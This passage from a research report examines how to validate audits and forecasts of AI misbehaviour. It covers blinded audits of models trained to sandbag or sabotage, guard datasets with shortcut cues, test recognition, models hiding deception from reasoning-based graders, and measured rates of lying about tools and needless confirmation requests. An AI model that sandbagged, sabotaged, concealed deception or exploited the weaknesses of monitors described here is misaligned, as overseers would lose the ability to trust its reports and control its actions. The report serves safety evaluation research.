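|---|---|---|
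| **10%** | 9 | 9 |
| **50%** | 5 | 1.8 |
| **85%** | 1.5 | 1.06 |
| **90%** | 1 | 1 |

The procedure in the last row finds nine in ten planted cases and is still worthless, so a detection rate alone is not evidence that a test works. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a proposed protocol for auditing AI agents, calls for reporting the false-flag rate alongside the detection rate wherever someone has measured an auditor's performance.

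Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, reported both kinds of error. They trained eight models to predict death or disability after a stroke, then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each, such as a risk factor that worked backwards. GPT-6 Astra audited all 32 models three times without knowing which had planted flaws, and could only request predictions from each model. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed copies (96%).

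Astra also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of the reports, and 60% of those failed the check that Liu and Yang had set in advance. They had expected at most 10% to fail. Most of the failures were real irregularities too small to pass, but 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. Each run produced about 11 checkable reports, so a hospital that knew only the 96% figure would be surprised by how much work it took to find the flaw that mattered.

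The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs amount to 23 successes on 24 models, with a 95% confidence interval of 80% to 99% for the success rate. Liu and Yang also wrote a script to look for the three kinds of flaw they had planted. It found all 24, which shows how much knowing the kinds of flaw in advance helps.

### Blinded audits of deliberately flawed models

AI researchers can train a hidden flaw into a model, called a "model organism", and ask auditors to find it. Marks and colleagues ran such a test as a game in 2025, and three of four teams discovered that the model had a hidden objective. The game was a weak test for false alarms because it did not include models without a hidden objective that were designed to mislead the auditors.

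Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) added such decoys in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means hiding a capability during an evaluation, which could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic split into two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some evaluations. The other three performed normally, but some had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives.

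The auditors first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts, and look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They flagged one of the two that were sandbagging, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three that weren't.

In a second phase of 80 person-hours, the auditors could also train the models on a few correct answers. Training on a single correct example restored the hidden ability in both sandbagging models, but the training sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging too. The auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training anyway to remove possible sandbagging. This is sensible because a developer that wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to decide whether it was sandbagging.

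Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) got a much better result on an easier task in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and compared them with two benign versions. An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations and summarised them. Bowman, who does a similar job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results. He identified all five models correctly, rating each saboteur more than 97% likely to be a saboteur and each benign model less than 50% likely.

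Working alone, the automated agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually marked the incriminating conversations correctly, but then hid them by averaging their scores with thousands of others. Bowman found the other two by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

Five models are too few to establish the detection rate or the false-flag rate. Three detections out of three are consistent with a true detection rate as low as 29%, and no false flags out of two are consistent with a false-flag rate as high as 84%. The saboteurs also did not try to hide their sabotage, and Treutlein and colleagues did not train them to recognize tests. The audit shows that Anthropic's procedure can catch a model that sabotages openly, which is useful to know but is a minimum requirement for such a procedure.

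Replacing human auditors with an AI agent allows far more trials. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools. With ordinary chat alone, it identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write varied openings for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that inspect a model's internal activity generally helped less.

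The scoring behind these rates was lenient, because the agent could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any of them was right. Every model also had a planted behaviour, so the rates do not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

### The bias from easy cases

Medical researchers have long run studies that recruit known patients and a separate group of healthy people. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, the patients tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy". The hospital study of bacterial infection described earlier had the same weakness. The review cites Lijmer and colleagues (1999), who examined 184 studies of diagnostic tests and found that this design overestimated performance about threefold compared with studies that enrolled patients from a single clinical population.

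The threefold figure refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, the odds of a flag among people with the disease divided by the odds among people without it. If a study finds 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the ratio is 81. If the true ratio were a third of that, and sensitivity and specificity were still equal, each would be about 84%. A clean result would then divide the odds of disease by about five instead of nine, which is still useful but considerably less so.

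Researchers keep using the design because it is cheap, and sometimes because they have little choice. Hyde, Ukoumunne and colleagues (2016), in *Methods for Evaluating Medical Tests and Biomarkers*, explain that they had to use it in a study of hearing tests for children starting school because prevalence was very low. *The diagnostic accuracy of serological tests for Lyme borreliosis in Europe* covers 57 studies of this type and only 18 that enrolled patients from one population. The reviewers rated all 57 at high risk of bias in patient selection because the design leaves out people who are hard to diagnose.

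The bias comes from drawing the two groups from different populations, so investigators can avoid it by drawing both from the same one. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* describes a study of patients suspected of having a blood clot in a deep vein. The researchers repeatedly combined the confirmed cases with a sample of the other patients, and their estimates of diagnostic accuracy were on average about the same as those from the full group. Sampling this way saves a lot of testing when a disease is rare, but it requires a population in which some people have the disease. For the gravest flaws, AI evaluators have no comparable population that includes models with the flaw.

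Evaluators can at least choose difficult controls. The benign models in the Anthropic audit misbehaved more than the company's released models do. Treutlein and colleagues report that if the controls had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the automated agent's scores alone would have exposed all three saboteurs. The same agent could therefore have caught one saboteur or all three, depending on which benign models were used as controls.

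### Whether trained-in flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws could also be easier to find than natural ones. Researchers usually plant a flaw by training a finished model further on examples that all concern one behaviour. A flaw added this way may leave clearer traces than one that develops gradually alongside everything else the model learns.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. The researchers trained each quirk into small models in seven ways and adjusted the training so that the models showed it about equally often. One tool, a second model that describes the first one's internal activity in words, led investigators to the quirk 41% of the time on average, but only 11% when the quirk had been blended into the model's original training, the most realistic method.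 The rate averaged 16% for new models taught to copy a quirky model's answers.

AuditBench shows a similar spread. The agent's average success rate across tools was 51.3% on models that learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker training against confessing, but 22.2% on models that learned from example conversations and had the stronger training. Several tools that helped the agent with the first group made it do worse with the second.

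Planting a flaw can also make it harder to find, by damaging the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with hidden decision rules and found that their conversation scored 86% as high as the original model's. Some could no longer give any reason for their decisions, so an auditor learned nothing by asking for one. In another set of 19 models, a tool that translates internal activity into likely words worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). So we can't assume that detection rates on planted flaws are too high. Wang and colleagues propose checking each model with a planted flaw for lost abilities and unnatural output before using it to judge a tool.

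A planted label does not guarantee that a model shows the flaw clearly. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used preregistered criteria to filter the AuditBench models by how clearly each showed its stated behaviour, and tested their own method on seven. If a model barely shows its planted behaviour, an auditor who finds nothing has not necessarily made a mistake.

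The usual response to these problems is to plant each flaw in many ways. Szablewski and colleagues recommend this and advise against drawing conclusions from any single model. If a tool works across all the methods, there is more reason to expect it to work on a natural flaw, although nobody knows whether natural flaws fall within the range those methods cover.

Researchers can also try a tool on flaws that nobody planted. Kane and colleagues did this with a method that briefly trains a small part of a model on examples of a suspected behaviour. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up faster. They tried it on a Qwen model that sometimes claims to have run code when it has not, a behaviour other researchers had discovered through a huge automated search of prompts. Training 5% of the adjustable parameters produced 64% of the effect of training all of them. Training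 5% produced none of the effect for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the search had looked for and not found. The method also distinguished a Gemma model that expresses distress in long conversations from two models that do not.

This is better evidence than another planted flaw would be, but only a few unplanted flaws are available to test on. People have already found these flaws, so they may be easier to detect than the ones that matter most. The auditor also has to suspect a particular behaviour before using the method.

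Failures on planted cases are often more informative than successes. If an automated agent misses saboteurs that make no effort to hide, it will probably miss careful ones too. This reasoning does not apply to the sandbagging game, because one team worked hard to fool the other. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be harder to detect than ones that start sandbagging by accident.

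### Shortcuts in the test set

Planted cases can also differ from sound ones in ways unrelated to the flaw. In *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations*, Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026) looked for such differences in three datasets for testing guards, programs that approve or block an AI agent's actions. They tried to recover the labels with rules too crude to detect whether an action was dangerous.

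In LinuxArena, agents work on live software, and some also carry out an attack. Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared 176 attacks with 400 honest runs using only the average length of the agent's commands. If you pick one of each at random, the attack has the shorter average command length 91% of the time.

In the second dataset, AgentDojo-Traj, a simple method flagged any tool on a list of those that usually appeared in unsafe steps. Its F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1, was 0.901, but only 0.495 on subject areas the list had not covered. A guard that had memorised the tool names would therefore score well on familiar subject areas but do much worse on a new kind of work.

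In the third dataset, AgentHarm-Traj, 525 of the 731 steps are unsafe. Flagging every step gives an F1 of 0.836, because F1 doesn't count safe steps correctly left unflagged. The same rule has a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

These results show that a guard could exploit the cues, but learning whether one does requires a separate experiment. Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded 64 steps from AgentDojo-Traj, intending to leave the agent's actions unchanged. When they replaced the tools' names with meaningless codes, the share of steps that Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked rose by 11 percentage points, and its measured accuracy fell from 73% to 62%. When they instead reworded the tag around text from outside sources, the share blocked fell by 8 points, and accuracy rose from 73% to 82%. Only the decisions on safe steps changed,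 and Haiku blocked every unsafe step throughout. The same edits had almost no effect on GPT-5.6 Luna.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger do not claim that the datasets are broken. Some cues are legitimate, since text from an untrusted source is riskier. On LinuxArena, an existing monitor could still distinguish attacks from honest runs when the commands were of similar length, so it was not relying on length alone. But the crude rules take little effort to run, and anyone who builds a set of planted cases should try a few before trusting a high score on it.

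### Selecting and training against a test

Even a fair measurement of a test's accuracy may no longer hold once developers use the test to decide what to build. How much accuracy the test loses depends on how they use it.

Suppose a developer's training methods produce a sound model one time in five, and a test clears 90% of sound models and 10% of flawed ones. The developer trains a model, discards it if the test flags it, and starts again with another method. In 100 attempts, 18 of the 20 sound models would pass, and so would 8 of the 80 flawed ones. A model that passes therefore has a 69% chance of being sound. Bayes' theorem applies in the usual way because the developer did not use the test to train any of the models.

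Suppose the developer instead uses the test during training and adjusts each model until it passes. Training tends to make the easiest change that improves the score. If hiding a flaw from the test is easier than removing it, nearly all the flawed models will end up passing, and a model that passes will have little more than the original 20% chance of being sound. This is the worst case. Training might also remove some flaws, but the developer could not tell from the test whether it had removed a flaw or hidden it.

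Selection is safer than training, but the 69% figure depends on some of the methods working. If none of them works, a flawed model will eventually pass, and there is a 90% chance that at least one will pass within 22 attempts. Developers should therefore report how many models they discarded, because a pass on the first attempt is stronger evidence than a pass after twenty failures. In practice, developers also use earlier scores to choose what to try next. This falls between pure selection and training, and following the scores more closely makes a pass weaker evidence.

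Developers can protect a test by keeping it out of training and using it rarely. Planted cases also become less useful once they are known. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that human auditors cannot replay a game after learning the answers, and that anyone can train on a set of flawed models once it is published. A developer that has already trained against a detector can still measure how much worse the detector has become by planting new flaws in models, putting those models through the same training, and counting how many of the flaws the detector still finds.

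## Forecasting misbehaviour rates and checking them after release

Planting flaws in a model can show how well an audit finds them, but not how often a new model will misbehave with real users. A developer can measure that rate after release. If it also forecasts the rate beforehand, it can compare the two to learn how far to trust the tests behind the forecast. This comparison is the closest AI developers have come to validating their tests against real outcomes.

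*Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* (Chan, 2024) suggested checking a developer's predictions against evaluations instead of real use. A regulator would give the developer the results of one set of evaluations and ask it to predict the results of a second set, which the developer could not run. A developer that did little better than chance probably does not understand how its model behaves outside its tests. Chan was unsure that this was worth the trouble, since the regulator could run more evaluations instead. That objection is much weaker when the developer has to predict the model's behaviour in real use, because nobody can observe that in advance.

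### Deployment simulation

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI makes such forecasts. Their method, deployment simulation, replays past conversations with a model that the company has not yet released. It has five steps:

1. *Sample past conversations.* The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
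2. *Generate the next reply.* The new model answers the message, in an environment as close as possible to the real service.
3. *Look for new misbehaviour.* An automated auditor searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. *Freeze the graders and predict.* For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fix a grader, which is a language model with written instructions. The share of simulated replies that it flags is the forecast.
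5. *Measure after release.* The researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The rest were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as presenting invented facts as true. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but retrospectively.

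### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI already had a set of difficult tests, called Challenging Prompts, made from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. These tests cover nine of the behaviours, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these comparisons. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

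Three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts got wrong concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so they could not predict whether the rate would rise or fall. On the other ten large changes, the simulation was right nine times and Challenging Prompts seven. On the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and Challenging Prompts nine, which is about the same as chance.

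A developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change a lot, so it needs to know how often a forecast of a large change comes true. In the same published figures, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 cases, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them. This is a good result, though the sample is small.

Forecasting the rate itself is harder. Williams and colleagues measure the error as a ratio:

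error = max(forecast / actual, actual / forecast).

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5, where an error of 2 means that the forecast was either double or half the real rate. Over 60 forecasts for three releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that gets this roughly right will correlate well with the outcome. The simplest such forecast is that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the old one. For the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.87 for this forecast and 0.88 for the simulation. Both have a median error of about 1.5.

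The table shows some of the simulation's best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Rate in GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate in GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lying about tools** | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| **Asking for needless confirmation** | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| **Help with violent wrongdoing** | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| **Encouraging emotional reliance** | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
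| **Presenting invented facts as true** | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| **"Calculator hacking"** | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools (first row) tripled, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. The simulation did worst on calculator hacking (last row), in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. It predicted that this behaviour would nearly disappear, but the behaviour tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The "nothing changes" forecast was never wrong by more than about a factor of five.

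Williams and colleagues had predicted in advance that the simulation would beat the "nothing changes" forecast overall, and it did not. They scored each forecast p by how unlikely it made the result. If the grader flagged K of N real replies, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

and lower is better. The simulation had the better score on 11 of the 20 behaviours but a slightly worse average. Common behaviours affect this average most. The simulation's large win on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its large loss on invented facts, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining difference.

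The simulation also had the smaller error on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only behaviours for which the "nothing changes" forecast was wrong. Still, a forecast that can never predict a change is of little use to a developer, even if its average score is good.

### How blind the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 in a public registry on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed their main forecasts on 20 April, when people had been using the model for weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the main forecasts were still made without knowledge of the results.

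After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes. It had miscalculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts, and correcting them made that method more accurate. It had also copied the old rate of invented facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the "nothing changes" forecast look less accurate than it was. The table shows how the corrections changed the comparisons. The p-value is the probability that the simulation would show an advantage at least this large if neither method were better.

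| Version of the forecasts | Wins against Challenging Prompts | p | Wins against "nothing changes" | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Filed on 6 March** | 7 of 9 | 0.13 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 |
| **Revised, filed on 20 April** | 8 of 9 | 0.006 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| **After corrections** | 6 of 9 | 0.047 | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

Williams and colleagues disclose all of this and warn against treating the last version as confirmation. The simulation probably predicts rates better than OpenAI's difficult prompts do, but the evidence comes mainly from one release, and the only forecasts filed before that release did not clearly beat either competing method.

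### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't match the real service. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own past conversations. This ruled out a difference in topics, so any gap between simulated and real rates beyond chance had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused the largest errors. Without its faults, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects that the main fault was generating replies with a different system from the one that runs ChatGPT, and has since corrected this.

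The mix of conversations also matters. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions then. Williams and colleagues now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

Tool use is harder to simulate than chat. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands whose results depend on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model run them on live systems could cause the damage that the developer wants to forecast. OpenAI used a second language model to simulate the commands' results for about 120,000 of its employees' sessions with Codex, its coding agent. When the simulating model had no other help, another model that compared a real session with a simulated one picked the simulated one as real only 11.6% of the time. That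 rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past results and read-only network services.

OpenAI has begun to publish forecasts when it releases a model. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), for example, it predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. The simulation had also improved, reproducing the real rates of the previous model, GPT-5.5, with a median error of 1.2. But OpenAI could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the method too much since then. A developer that keeps improving its method will face this problem repeatedly unless it also runs the old version until the real rates are known.

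OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could check this result against the flags Astra receives in real use.

### Models that recognise tests

Replaying real conversations should also make it harder for a model to recognise a test and behave well because of it, since everything before the last reply is genuine. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 by asking a separate copy of the model whether each transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, and for any thoughts about how others would grade or monitor it. The table compares real and simulated conversations with two groups of alignment tests, one for scheming against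 the model's overseers and one for cheating on tasks.

| | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Scheming tests | Cheating tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A copy judges it to be a test** | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% |
| **Reasoning mentions an alignment test** | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% |
| **Reasoning about grading or monitoring** | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% |

The copy also correctly labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from ordinary tests of coding, mathematics and research questions. It seems to have relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mislabelled as tests came from people who were trying the model out or doing homework.

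These figures are a serious warning about conventional alignment tests, but they don't measure how much recognition changes behaviour. A copy that can spot a test when asked may not have noticed it during the test. The other two measures come closer to what the model noticed, but they count only the cases where it wrote that down.

### Repeating the method with public conversations

Outsiders cannot see OpenAI's conversations, so its researchers tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. WildChat's creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to older models in exchange for consent to publish the transcripts. Williams and colleagues had three newer models answer 100,000 of these conversations. The average error was 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. Forecasts from WildChat were right about which of two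 models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.65 on a logarithmic scale, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. WildChat messages also elicited calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although people wrote those messages before the behaviour existed.

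Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid that reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviours rose only from 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which a grader can hardly judge without knowing what the model thought.

The forecasts were much worse for six behaviours connected with agents and tools, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors for these about 37 times as large as those for other behaviours. That figure must use a different scale from the averages of 3.6 and 4.0, because most of the misaligned behaviours in those averages are among the six. The forecasts were weak here because about two thirds of the conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

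Researchers can also use public conversations to compare companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates scenarios to provoke dangerous behaviour, and the two methods ranked those models almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs dangerous behaviour, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults. They don't know which explanation is right, and agreement between the two tests can't settle the question without data on real outcomes.

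### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone queries

OpenAI says its simulations cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Even at that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would have a 37% chance of containing no cases. Forecasting rarer behaviours requires more than replaying conversations at random.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses near misses. A model's replies to the same query vary, so a query that it refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. The paper calls the chance that a query produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. Two queries that both failed in a test may have elicitation probabilities of 1 in 100 and 1 in a billion, and a count of failures ignores this difference.

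The method estimates this probability for every query in a small test and extrapolates from the ten highest. Let p be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and assume that for large n the scores fall on a straight line:

log(1/n) = aψ + b.

They estimate a and b from the ten highest scores and extend the line to larger n. The assumption of a straight line comes from extreme value theory, in which the highest values of many random quantities follow one of three standard patterns. The line corresponds to one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

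In practice, if p is written as 1 in 10^z, z shrinks by the same proportion each time n grows tenfold. Suppose that 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 1 in a million (z = 6), and 1 in 1,000 has one above 1 in 10,000 (z = 4). Each tenfold step then cuts z by a third, so the forecast is that 1 query in 10,000 has a probability above 0.2%, and 1 in 100,000 has one above 1.7%. A developer could predict that some query will elicit the behaviour fairly easily after release, even though none did in the test.

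Small errors in the starting probabilities become large errors in the forecast. If the test had given a second probability of about 1 in 3,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 1 query in 100,000 would be about 6.8%. At 1 in 30,000, it would be about 0.3%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers used up to 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have missed by much more, though mostly where the probabilities were all tiny. An ordinary bell curve fitted to all the scores had a larger average error, 2.4 orders of magnitude. It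 was also too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extrapolation, and this difference may matter more for a safety forecast.

Most of these experiments measured the chance that a model would produce one exact harmful sentence, which takes little computing. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 replies per query and counted those that contained a key term. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. This measure is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it takes far more computing.

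The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of queries, at least a thousand times further than they checked. They drew the test queries and the later ones from the same source, but real attackers change their queries when the first ones fail. The study did not examine how this affects the forecasts.

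### Sampling where harm is likely

A developer can also look for rare harms where it expects to find them. Suppose a harm occurs only in risky conversations, which make up 1 in 100,000 of all conversations, and the model misbehaves in 1% of those. The overall rate is then 1 in 10 million, so finding about 100 cases would take a random sample of a billion conversations. If the developer can pick out the risky conversations, it could find about as many cases by replaying 10,000 of them.

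The developer then has to correct for having chosen them. In general,

overall rate = sum over groups of (group's share of all conversations × rate within the group).

Here the risky group's share is 1/100,000 and its measured rate is 100/10,000, so the estimate is 1 in 10 million. With 100 cases, it should be accurate to within about 20%. The developer still has to screen about a billion conversations to find 10,000 risky ones, but a filter that takes little compute can do the screening. A service with 100 million conversations a day would reach a billion in ten days.

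The result depends heavily on the filter, and its two kinds of error have very different effects. The table shows these effects when the developer replays 10,000 flagged conversations and assumes that the rest are harmless.

| Filter | Share flagged | Expected cases | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flags exactly the risky conversations** | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| **Also flags nine harmless ones for each risky one** | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
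| **Flags only a tenth of the risky ones** | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 1 in 100 million |

A filter that is too broad makes the estimate less precise but still right on average, whereas one that is too narrow makes it ten times too low. The developer can't detect this error from the sample, because it contains the same 100 cases as it would with a perfect filter.

The developer can check for this by also sampling conversations that the filter did not flag, but the sample would have to be very large. If 10,000 of them contained no cases, the developer could conclude only, by the rule of three, that the rate among unflagged conversations is below 3 in 10,000, which is 3,000 times the rate in question. Lowering that limit to 1 in 10 million would take 30 million conversations. If one case did turn up among the 10,000, it would represent 1 in 10,000 of all conversations, and the estimate would jump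 to about a thousand times the true rate. Weighted sampling therefore works well when there is good independent evidence about where the harm occurs, but otherwise it gives little more than a lower bound.

Williams and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for future versions of deployment simulation. Other researchers apply the same idea, called importance sampling, to the replies to a single query. They draw replies from a distribution q in which harmful ones are more common than in the model's own distribution p, then weight each harmful reply by p/q. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests this on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. For most requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. But 10,000 ordinary samples contain few or no harmful replies when the true rate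 is below about 1 in 10,000, so the comparison can't confirm weighted estimates below that rate.

Two papers from September 2026, *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, cite subset simulation, an engineering method that Au and Beck published in 2001 for estimating small probabilities of failure. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of cases reach the first level of danger, and a tenth of the cases at each level reach the next, then the probability of reaching the sixth level is 1 in a million, and a few thousand samples may be enough to estimate it. The method needs a score for how close each case came to failure. It can badly underestimate the probability of harms that occur suddenly, without passing through the earlier levels.

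### Errors that a check after release can miss

In deployment simulation, the same grader produces the forecast and the result, so its mistakes can cancel out. Suppose an error-free grader would give a forecast of 2 cases per 100,000 replies and a result of 10, so the forecast is too low by a factor of 5. If the actual grader also wrongly flags 20 harmless replies per 100,000 each time, the figures become 22 and 30, and the forecast appears too low by a factor of only 1.4. If the grader instead misses half the cases both times, the figures become 1 and 5, which have the same ratio as before, so the comparison doesn't reveal the missed cases.

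The problem is worst for deception. Many of OpenAI's graders look for it in the model's written reasoning, but OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra can control that reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. If a new model concealed its deception well, the grader would find little of it both before and after release, and the forecast would look very accurate. Human reviewers could grade a random sample of replies without seeing the grader's verdicts, but for behaviours this rare they would need a very large sample to find the missed cases. The grader also identifies only bad replies, which may or may not have harmed anyone.

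Old conversations also leave out new uses of a model. The four models in the study were similar and were released within about seven months, so people probably used them in much the same way. Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. When a developer gives a model a new tool, past conversations contain no examples of people using it, so even weighted sampling can't find any.

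The study also left out some existing uses: temporary chats, conversations with file attachments, business accounts, and software that connects to the models directly. It excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to learn from their conversations, and someone planning a crime may well be among them. Finally, the simulation covers only one reply at a time. The team saw no meaningful improvement when it tried simulating several, but a model that gradually led a user astray over a long conversation might show little sign of it in any single reply.

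## Learning from harms that occur

Comparing test results with harms that occurred is a stricter check than deployment simulation, which relies on a grader's flags. Investigators do not need a trial for this, but they must know which people or systems were harmed and what the test had shown about them beforehand.

### Cohort and case-control studies

In a cohort study, investigators test everyone at the start, wait until some come to harm, and compare the test results of those harmed with everyone else's. The accuracy study of the Galleri blood test worked this way. The design gives sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value, but if a harm affects 1 in 10,000 people, investigators must test about 350,000 people to see 35 harms.

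In a case-control study, investigators start with people who were harmed, choose a few unharmed people from the same population as controls for each, and look up everyone's earlier results. With 35 harms and three controls for each, they need 140 results. The population must still be large enough to produce the harms, but investigators don't need to test most of it. As with planted cases, they choose the ratio of harmed to unharmed people, so they must get the base rate from another source.

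The test must use evidence collected before the harm occurred. Gann, Hennekens and Stampfer (1995), in *A prospective evaluation of plasma prostate-specific antigen for detection of prostatic cancer*, drew on stored blood from nearly 15,000 American doctors, collected at the start of a drug trial. Ten years later, they measured prostate-specific antigen (PSA) in the samples of 366 men who had developed prostate cancer and 1,098 who had not. The usual cut-off flagged 73% of the men diagnosed within four years and cleared 91% of the controls. These results could not have affected the men's treatment during those ten years because nobody had yet tested the samples for PSA.

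An AI developer could copy this by keeping every model it runs. When one causes harm, evaluators could give a new test to that model and to several that had caused no harm.

### Suicide-risk prediction

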